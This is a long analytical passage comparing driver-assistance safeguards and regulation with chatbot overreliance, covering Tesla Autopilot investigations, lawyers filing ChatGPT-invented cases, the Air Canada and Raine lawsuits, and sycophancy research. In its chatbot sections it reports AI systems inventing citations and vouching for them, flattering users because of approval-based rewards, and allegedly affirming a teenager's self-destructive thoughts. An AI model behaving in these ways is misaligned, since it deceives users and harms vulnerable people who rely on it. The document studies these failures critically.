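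The helpful disclosures reached people while they were deciding whether to accept an answer, and usually gave them a reason to doubt it or a way to check it. A link lets users compare the answer with something else. "I'm not sure" concerns the question at hand, and users can see a contradiction on the page. The reminder to verify was general, but it came with each piece of advice and told people what to do. A manual, by contrast, describes failures the driver may not encounter for years.

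This kind of disclosure is hard to provide in a car. Ford could have warned drivers travelling above 65 mph that the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle, since the car measured its own speed. But the message would have appeared on almost every motorway trip, and drivers would soon have stopped noticing it. Showing it only when there was a stopped vehicle ahead would be much better, but a car that could recognise the vehicle reliably enough to do that could also brake for it.

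A chatbot user can finish checking an answer in a few minutes, but a driver has to keep watching for the whole trip. Telling drivers about a system's limit does little to help them stay alert, and it did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments.

### The cost of too much doubt

Showing people that a system is uncertain can discourage them from following its advice even when it is right. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words in red reduced the rate at which people switched to bad advice on the logic questions from 56 to 38 percent. The rate for good advice also fell, from 66 to 52 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. In the experiment on medical questions, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again, so a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to a competitor whose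 chatbot sounds certain.

How much it helps to doubt a system depends on how accurate the system is. The table below applies the agreement rates from the experiment on explanations and sources to two hypothetical chatbots, one that is right half the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Users correct if the AI is right 50% of the time | Users correct if the AI is right 90% of the time |
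|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With the weaker chatbot, sources alone work best. With the stronger one, an explanation helps more than sources. It makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, but most of the extra answers they accept because of it are right. Real users would probably adjust to a more accurate chatbot, so the exact figures matter less than the change in which option works best. The figures also weight every error equally, whereas for a question about a drug dose, it may be worth rejecting several right answers to avoid one wrong one.

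A company can therefore have a good reason not to add the strongest possible warning. But it can't assume that the warning it chose works, because similar disclosures had very different effects in these experiments. A statement of limits is good evidence of what the company told its users but much weaker evidence that the company reduced the danger, especially if its own records show people using the system just as they did before.

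## What design can do beyond disclosure, and what it costs

A carmaker that wants to do more than warn can limit where the automation works, check whether drivers are paying attention, or take the feature away from those who aren't. These measures all inconvenience some careful drivers. Whether they are worth it depends on how much misuse they stop and how much good the automation did without them.

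### How the safeguards work

A geofence compares the car's position with a map and prevents much of the use on unapproved roads, without the driver having to do anything. But a map doesn't show rain or worn lane markings, so a geofenced car can still be outside its design domain on an approved road.

A driver-facing camera estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, which tracks attention much more closely than steering-wheel torque does. The software also needs a rule for how much looking away is too much, and with a poor rule even a good camera can miss a distracted driver, as Ford's BlueCruise showed. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would never have set off its alert. Under the Euro NCAP rule, which adds up the time spent looking away, the same driver would get a warning after about 10.4 seconds.

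Alerts usually escalate from a message to a chime and then to slowing the car, because drivers can miss a gentle alert and would not put up with a harsh one every time. A lockout goes further and disables the feature for the rest of the trip or longer. Its main advantage is that it immediately penalizes drivers for ignoring the alerts, whereas most lapses of attention have no consequences for them.

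Carmakers can also make it easier for drivers to stay involved. In some cars, the steering assistance gives way when the driver nudges the wheel, then resumes by itself. IIHS calls this cooperative steering, and its test protocol, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), covers it along with driver monitoring.

### Making people answer first

A designer can hold back an AI's advice until the user has thought about the question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw each suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these versions less. The people who most enjoy hard thinking gained the most.

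Later trials suggest that answering first helps only partly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered alone first, but on the logic questions, people who got no reminder still switched to bad advice more than half the time. Answering first seems to make people more attached to their own answer, which is useful mainly when that answer is good.

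A driver can't decide how to steer and then check that decision against the car's before acting. The longest record of what safeguards do in driving comes from NHTSA's investigations of Autopilot.

### The 2017 closing

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017. Its Office of Defects Investigation found no defect, and no incident in which Autopilot or the automatic brakes had failed to perform as designed (*ODI Resume*, 2017). The brakes had not reacted to a lorry crossing the road, but none of the dozen carmakers NHTSA surveyed said that its brakes could be expected to do so in models up to 2016.

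NHTSA did consider misuse. It ordered Tesla to explain what kinds its engineers had thought about, and they had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. In September 2016, Tesla had also added a lockout that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver didn't respond properly to alerts. NHTSA concluded that these precautions appeared to address any unreasonable risk from misuse. In a footnote, it wrote that makers have a responsibility "to design with the inattentive driver in mind".

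So NHTSA already accepted that a maker must allow for foreseeable misuse, but it lacked evidence of whether Tesla's precautions worked. The lockout was four months old, and the investigation covered fewer than 44,000 cars. Most of the incidents it reviewed also left drivers less than three seconds to react, which may have made inattention look like a smaller problem than it was. NHTSA said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

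### What 956 crashes showed

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation, prompted by 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded this in June 2022 to a fuller one, numbered EA22-002. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

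| Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard |
| 145 | The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road |
| 111 | The car left the road after the driver seems to have switched off the steering function by accident |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Among the 135 crashes with data on drivers' responses, 82 percent of drivers braked in the last second before impact or not at all. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, was almost a repeat of Williston. A Tesla hit the side of a lorry turning across a highway.

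NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) points out that these drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's monitoring. The crash counts show that the monitoring repeatedly passed drivers who weren't ready to take over, though the counts can't show how common such inattention was.

The accidental switch-offs are harder to call misuse. Autopilot resisted small steering movements, and if the driver pushed harder, the steering function switched off while the cruise control stayed on. A driver could then think the car was still steering when nobody was. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested used cooperative steering instead. In 2017, NHTSA had looked for a pattern of this confusion and found none.

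NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It blamed a mismatch between a system that would do a great deal almost anywhere and weak checks on the driver. Between 2017 and 2024, NHTSA moved from asking whether Tesla had thought about misuse to asking whether drivers were still misusing the system. The second question is better, but a regulator can answer it only after many people have driven the cars.

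### The recall and the query into it

On December 12, 2023, before NHTSA closed that investigation, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with the steering function. The recall's official subject is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that in certain circumstances its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation, so the recall is weaker evidence of what Tesla believed than its title suggests.

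The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering function on and off, and added checks for use away from controlled-access highways and near traffic lights or stop signs. It also suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware got the update first. Tesla did not announce a geofence, and it assured owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that the remedy did not disable the function. Most of the listed changes were better warnings, and only the suspension took the function away from inattentive drivers.

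Because Tesla could send the update over the air, it had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is high for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers changed their habits.

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for this query lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with reported injuries, and mentions concerns from preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Making a safeguard optional is a bad way to protect people from inattentive drivers, because the drivers who choose it probably need it least.

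The 20 crashes are weak evidence either way. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds from August 2022 to the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month, while 20 in four and a half months is fewer than five a month. That apparent drop is large, but Tesla was still rolling out the update, some crashes may have gone unreported, and NHTSA did not present the 20 as a full count or give the number of miles driven with the new software. To judge the remedy, NHTSA would need crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, from the same cars on similar roads.

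NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion to the query, more than two and a half years after opening it. It has turned some of its attention to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation of that system to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It concerns how the system performs in reduced visibility, according to Electrek.

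### What IIHS asks of carmakers

Ratings can put pressure on carmakers without proof of a defect. Automotive Fleet reported that for a "good" rating, IIHS requires a system to ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. If they aren't, the car must escalate its alerts and then follow a suitable emergency procedure. Unlike the Euro NCAP rule about glances, this requirement also covers the hands, which a driver needs when the car fails in a bend.

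IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, after hoping to do so in 2022. It rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The acceptable system was in the Lexus LS. The poor ones included systems in the Tesla Model 3 and the Ford Mustang Mach-E, according to Autobody News' *IIHS Ratings Expose Driving Automation Flaws*.

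The ratings and NHTSA's description of Tesla as an "industry outlier" can both be right, though they seem to conflict. NHTSA was objecting to the combination of weak monitoring and a very permissive system, while IIHS was comparing each safeguard with its own standard. But if 11 of 14 systems fall short, matching competitors is weak evidence that a car was safe. The acceptable rating shows that better safeguards were possible in a car on sale, but not that they prevent crashes, because IIHS rated the safeguards and not the cars' crash records.

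### How drivers respond

Drivers respond to alerts, but they sometimes learn to satisfy them without paying more attention. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla on Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and set off 3,858 attention alerts, about one every three miles. They usually reacted to the first reminder. But as they learned how the reminders worked, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds before and after a reminder.

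About half of those alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Alerts that are wrong half the time annoy drivers and lead them to treat alerts as a chore. Drivers tolerate less than designers hope even from ordinary safety features, and only about half leave lane departure prevention switched on, according to Cicchino (2024) in *Convenience or safety system?*, the full report of the IIHS crash study. A camera should raise fewer false alarms than a torque sensor, so some of the annoyance comes from cheap sensors rather than from monitoring itself.

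Stricter monitoring doesn't obviously drive people away. General Motors' Super Cruise has both a camera and a geofence. Cicchino reports that drivers who used it had it on for 40 percent of their miles on the roads where it worked, though it was never used in 28 percent of the cars that had it. Counting those cars as zero, the average was about 29 percent. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which had neither a geofence nor hands-free driving, the average was between 8 and 20 percent of motorway miles, depending on the version. The drivers and cars were different, and people may like hands-free driving enough to accept a camera.

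A camera also creates a record of the driver's face and habits, and some people will object to that even if the camera works well. A maker could reduce the intrusion by analysing the images inside the car and deleting them at once. But investigators learned how BlueCruise had misread its drivers partly because Ford's system had saved its data and a photograph. A maker that keeps nothing will have more trouble noticing when its monitoring fails. Keeping a few seconds of data around a crash, with limits on who can see it, seems a reasonable compromise, although it would miss the much larger number of lapses that end harmlessly.

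### Whether the automation prevents crashes

Annoyance and lost privacy are real drawbacks, but carmakers' strongest objection to safeguards is that they could lead to more deaths. If Level 2 automation prevents crashes, a geofence or a lockout sends some people back to a more dangerous way of driving. The strength of this objection depends on whether the automation does prevent crashes.

In 2017 NHTSA calculated from Tesla's data that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering function. But NHTSA explains in a footnote that the rates cover all miles driven, not just miles on Autopilot, so we can't tell from them what Autopilot did while it was on. The comparison was also partly between different cars, because only about a third of them had been driven before they got the software.

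Comparing miles on Autopilot with other miles has a different problem, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways. In 2021, American interstates carried 26 percent of the miles driven but had only 10 percent of the crashes, according to figures in Cicchino. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about 38 percent of the average for all roads. A system used only on interstates would appear to cut crashes per mile by about 62 percent compared with driving in general, even if it had no effect on safety. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's published figures for road type and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

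Tesla's crash rates also usually count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's rates with national rates for all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look several times safer than they are.

The 2024 IIHS study avoided some of these problems by comparing cars of the same make with and without a Level 2 system, and by looking at the crashes such a system might prevent. The table compares cars with the system to cars that had only the matching crash avoidance features, such as automatic braking.

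| Crashes per mile driven | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the car in front | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW models, leaving the lane | 11% lower, but could be chance | No significant difference |

The last column of the Nissan results shows that cars with the Level 2 system also had a lower crash rate on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane-centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be one factor. IIHS (2024) explains that Rogues with the system were more likely to have them, and that the reduction in lane departures was larger in the dark. Without the slow-road comparison, a carmaker could in good faith have advertised a 26 percent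 reduction.

This doesn't prove that the systems have no benefit. Cicchino knew which cars had them but not when drivers switched them on. Suppose drivers used a system for 20 percent of their motorway miles and it halved the crashes in those miles. Total motorway crashes would fall by only 10 percent. The difference found for BMW was about that size and could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 32 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase. The study could have missed a moderate increase in danger for the same reason. These were also early systems, and newer ones may well do better.

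Super Cruise is an example of a more carefully guarded system. An earlier study of General Motors cars found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between those with it and those without. That is mildly encouraging about hands-free driving, but it doesn't support the idea that limiting such a system leads to more deaths.

Even a very good Level 2 system couldn't prevent most crashes. Only about 6 percent of the crashes reported to American police in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used the system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3 percent of all reported crashes, and ordinary crash avoidance features already prevent some of those. In the same IIHS study, forward collision warnings and automatic braking cut the Nissans' rear-end crashes on motorways by about half. These features need no attention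 monitoring because they don't take over the driving. A carmaker can lock a driver out of automated steering and leave automatic braking on, so on present evidence the driver loses mostly convenience.

The calculation would change if a future system clearly prevented crashes. Suppose drivers would have 1,000 crashes without the system and 800 with it, and an annoying camera leads a tenth of them to stop using the system. Those drivers would have 100 crashes instead of 80. On safety grounds, the camera would still be worth fitting if it prevented more than 20 of the 720 crashes among drivers who kept using the system, or about 3 percent.

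## How far the argument carries over to chatbots

A geofence works because engineers can map suitable roads, and a driver-facing camera works because a driver should be looking through the windscreen. Chatbots have no obvious counterpart to either. People use the same chatbot to draft a contract, plan a holiday and ask about chest pain, and there is no single place an attentive user should be looking.

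The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is inadequate because it gives users nothing specific to look out for. Tesla's on-screen notice at least mentioned faded lane markings, which a driver can see.

The errors are also harder to notice. When lane-keeping fails, the car drifts, but an invented court case comes with party names and a date, just like a real one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present made-up facts as fluently, and often as confidently, as true ones, and that citations and tidy formatting make the answers seem more expert. They also warn that a general-purpose tool can create an "illusion of universal competence". For example, a student who gets good help with chemistry may expect equally good advice about tax.

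A chatbot's manner affects trust too. It asks follow-up questions and expresses sympathy, and some users become attached to it.

Chatbot users can usually check an answer at their own pace, so the research on vigilance is a weaker excuse for them than for drivers.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised law for about 30 years and testified that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

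Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases. Schwartz and a colleague then filed the supposed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He added that the case would have looked quite different if they had owned up when Avianca first raised the problem.

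The argument for blaming the user is about as strong here as it gets. Schwartz may not have known about this limit, but a lawyer's duty to read the cases he cites doesn't depend on where he found them. He had plenty of time to look up the handful of decisions, and doing so didn't require him to stay alert for hours.

Blaming lawyers has not stopped them from filing material invented by AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such filings, and it had passed 500 entries by November 2025. He says new cases rose that year from about two a week to two or three a day. This count has the same weakness as the crash counts, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly.

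Judges have responded with heavier penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others. Two months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. He said he had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not read the result before filing it.

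These lawyers had a professional duty to check, and by 2025 most of their colleagues had heard of *Mata*. If people in that position still don't check, a warning under the chat window is unlikely to make ordinary users do so. This doesn't reduce the lawyers' fault, but it does make the mistake very easy for a developer to predict. Software can partly guard against it by looking up citations in a database before showing them. This would catch cases that don't exist, but not real cases that the chatbot has misdescribed. The lawyers' clients would also benefit, because they can lose a case through a shortcut they knew nothing about.

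### A customer who could have checked another page

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same site with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused his claim and argued that he could have followed the link.

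In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was right and another wrong. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

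Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot in that he accepted a wrong answer, but it is hard to see what he did wrong. Checking makes sense when there is some reason for doubt, and he had asked the airline about its own rules. His position resembles that of a driver reading the two conflicting passages in Ford's manual. If he had instead asked a general chatbot about Air Canada's fares, he would have had an obvious reason to check with the airline.

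The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot this was. But the tribunal's reasoning about the customer applies equally to a language model. The case also shows that a company can give its chatbot a defined domain. An airline can limit its chatbot to travel questions and have it quote the fare rules word for word.

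### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleging defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, among other things. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over thousands of chats, affirmed his self-destructive thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. The parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The choices they list include a memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and a tendency to keep conversations going.

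The parents also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They say the systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). They also claim that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the parents have a plausible example of the reasonable alternative design that American courts look for.

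OpenAI responded in November 2025 that, so far as anything could be called the cause, Adam's harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Booth, 2025, in the *Guardian*). Its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and included a warning not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that the company accused him of repeatedly disguising his intentions to get round the safeguards.

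The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. That is a fair reason to wait for the full record before judging the conversations, but some of the company's arguments look weak whatever the transcripts contain.

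The clause about a sole source of truth has little to do with the allegations. It warns against believing false statements, whereas the parents mainly complain about encouragement and about information they say was dangerous because it could be used, so checking the facts elsewhere would not have protected their son.

A company that pleads misuse assumes that the user could have chosen to follow the rule in its terms. That is a reasonable assumption about an experienced lawyer but a poor one about a suicidal teenager, whose judgement and self-control are in danger. The rule might still be worth having, but the company can't expect it to do much to protect the people most likely to break it.

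The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI's model often responded with something useful, which counts against any claim that it simply failed to respond to the danger. But they also make "unforeseeable use" hard for OpenAI to maintain, because a system that produced so many referrals had a record of the danger. Ford's two alerts in San Antonio raise a similar problem, since a maker has reason to try something else when a warning keeps failing with the same person.

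OpenAI's best argument is probably about causation. Adam had suicidal thoughts earlier, so he might have died without ever using ChatGPT, just as the drunk driver in Philadelphia might have crashed in any car. The parents don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they will need evidence that it made a difference.

It isn't clear that ChatGPT was working as specified, either. The parents say it was "functioning exactly as designed", but they also say in their complaint that OpenAI had published specifications meant to prevent this harm. These claims could both be true, because a developer can write down how a model should behave and then train it in a way that rewards something else. By contrast, when a carmaker's engineers write the rule that a five-second glance triggers an alert, the car follows it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards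 could become less reliable in long conversations. That limit is more useful to know about than the fact that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

### The related lawsuits

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, to which strict product liability would not apply.

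Other courts have split on such questions. A federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, because the claims concerned specific design features. A California court had earlier dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes both decisions. The Florida approach seems more sensible, because whether a safeguard was worth having doesn't depend on whether the customer bought an object or a subscription. The EU's new liability directive expressly covers software.

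National Law Review also raises a difficulty about alternative designs. Developers admit they often can't explain why a model produced particular words, so a plaintiff can't point to a faulty line of code. The difficulty is smaller for safeguards outside the model. A company can add parental controls or hand a conversation to a person without being able to explain the model's output. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. Courts often restrict the use of later improvements as evidence of earlier fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but the announcement suggests the controls were feasible.

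Some newer lawsuits are closer to ordinary overreliance. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A warning not to rely on the output alone at least addresses the danger in cases like these.

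Other suits involve people who never used the chatbot, including three over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the gunman merely looked up facts for a crime he had already decided on, the case is much like the swindler's letters, and overreliance has nothing to do with it. But one plaintiff alleges that the chatbot encouraged him, which is a different matter.

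On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe and of falsely presenting it as "trustworthy and reliable". Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states also treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The safety charge resembles California's case over the name "Autopilot". If the states prove it, OpenAI's disclaimers will count for less, because users will also have heard reassurances that were probably more prominent.

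### How training for approval produces flattery

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter them even if the raters only slightly prefer agreement. If raters favour the agreeable answer 55 percent of the time, a model that always gives the answer they are more likely to favour will agree every time. In practice, developers limit how far training can change a model, which reduces the effect but may not remove it.

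OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

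A simple example shows how a small change in the weights could do this. Suppose a user has a bad idea, and the two rewards score the possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total with thumbs-up at 10% | Total with thumbs-up at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the problem | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Praises the idea | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 10 percent, training favours the honest answer. Above about 29 percent, it favours praise, though nobody has asked for flattery.

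OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version's results on standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a bad way to detect flattery, because flattery makes users like the model more.

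This update can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because OpenAI released it afterwards. OpenAI withdrew it about a week after its release and less than three weeks after he died, according to Edelson, the law firm representing his parents. Their claim concerns GPT-4o as he used it in the months before his death. The episode is still evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, and OpenAI must have known about the danger from late April 2025.

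Later experiments tested the effect of a friendly manner separately from other changes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, including on medical questions. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models retrained to sound cold did not get worse in the same way, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result. This is worrying because sad users may be the ones who most want warmth and also most need accuracy.

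In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the 11 models they examined endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

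A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings and keeps the version they return to may increase unearned trust without meaning to. Carmakers have no close equivalent to this process. Drivers come to trust a lane-keeper largely because it works, but people can trust a flattering chatbot more even as its answers get worse. This difference strengthens the case for blaming the designer, and it is also why some people call such a chatbot misaligned but wouldn't call a lane-keeper that.

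### Measured reliance in medicine and programming

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice was sound. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

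The study compared doctors who received bad advice with doctors who received good advice, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone. Part of the gap may be due to the good advice helping the second group. But these were trained professionals who had been taught about AI's weaknesses, and many still followed wrong advice.

Members of the public can also fail to get or use correct advice from a chatbot, which is a different problem from overreliance. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at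 home. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick up a correct suggestion. A stronger warning to doubt the answers might have made this worse. The study shows how little a test of the model alone can reveal about the joint system of person and model.

The clearest result in programming is about how people judge their own work. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The speed result is out of date, because coding models have improved a great deal since then. Developers may well still misjudge their speed, though, since better tools don't necessarily give people better feedback about their own performance.

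All three studies used models that are now old, and current models make fewer mistakes. As with the lane-keeper that fails once in 1,000 trips, fewer mistakes will mean less harm only if users don't cut back their checking even faster. Nobody can tell from the models' scores whether users have done so.

### What carries over from driving

The foreseeability part of the argument carries over best to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. The estimate came out after Adam Raine's death, so it is better evidence of what the company could foresee in the later cases than in his. Chatbots' invented citations have been just as predictable since 2023.

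The weakness of general warnings carries over too, although a chatbot's warning can at least appear beside the doubtful answer.

Other parts of the argument fit some chatbot cases and not others:

| | Level 2 car | Legal research | Airline's chatbot | User in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear domain of use? | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| How long does the user have to check? | Seconds | Days | Minutes | Any length of time, but checking facts may not help |
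| What can the company see of the danger? | Where the driver looks | Very little | Very little | What the user writes |

The lapse of attention is the hardest part of the argument to apply to chatbots. A camera can record that a driver looked away for 1.6 seconds, but OpenAI can't see whether a lawyer has opened a legal database in another window. It might see that he never clicked a link, but he may have checked the case elsewhere. A rule that locked out careless lawyers would therefore be hard to apply fairly, and it makes more sense to improve the answers and leave checking to the profession.

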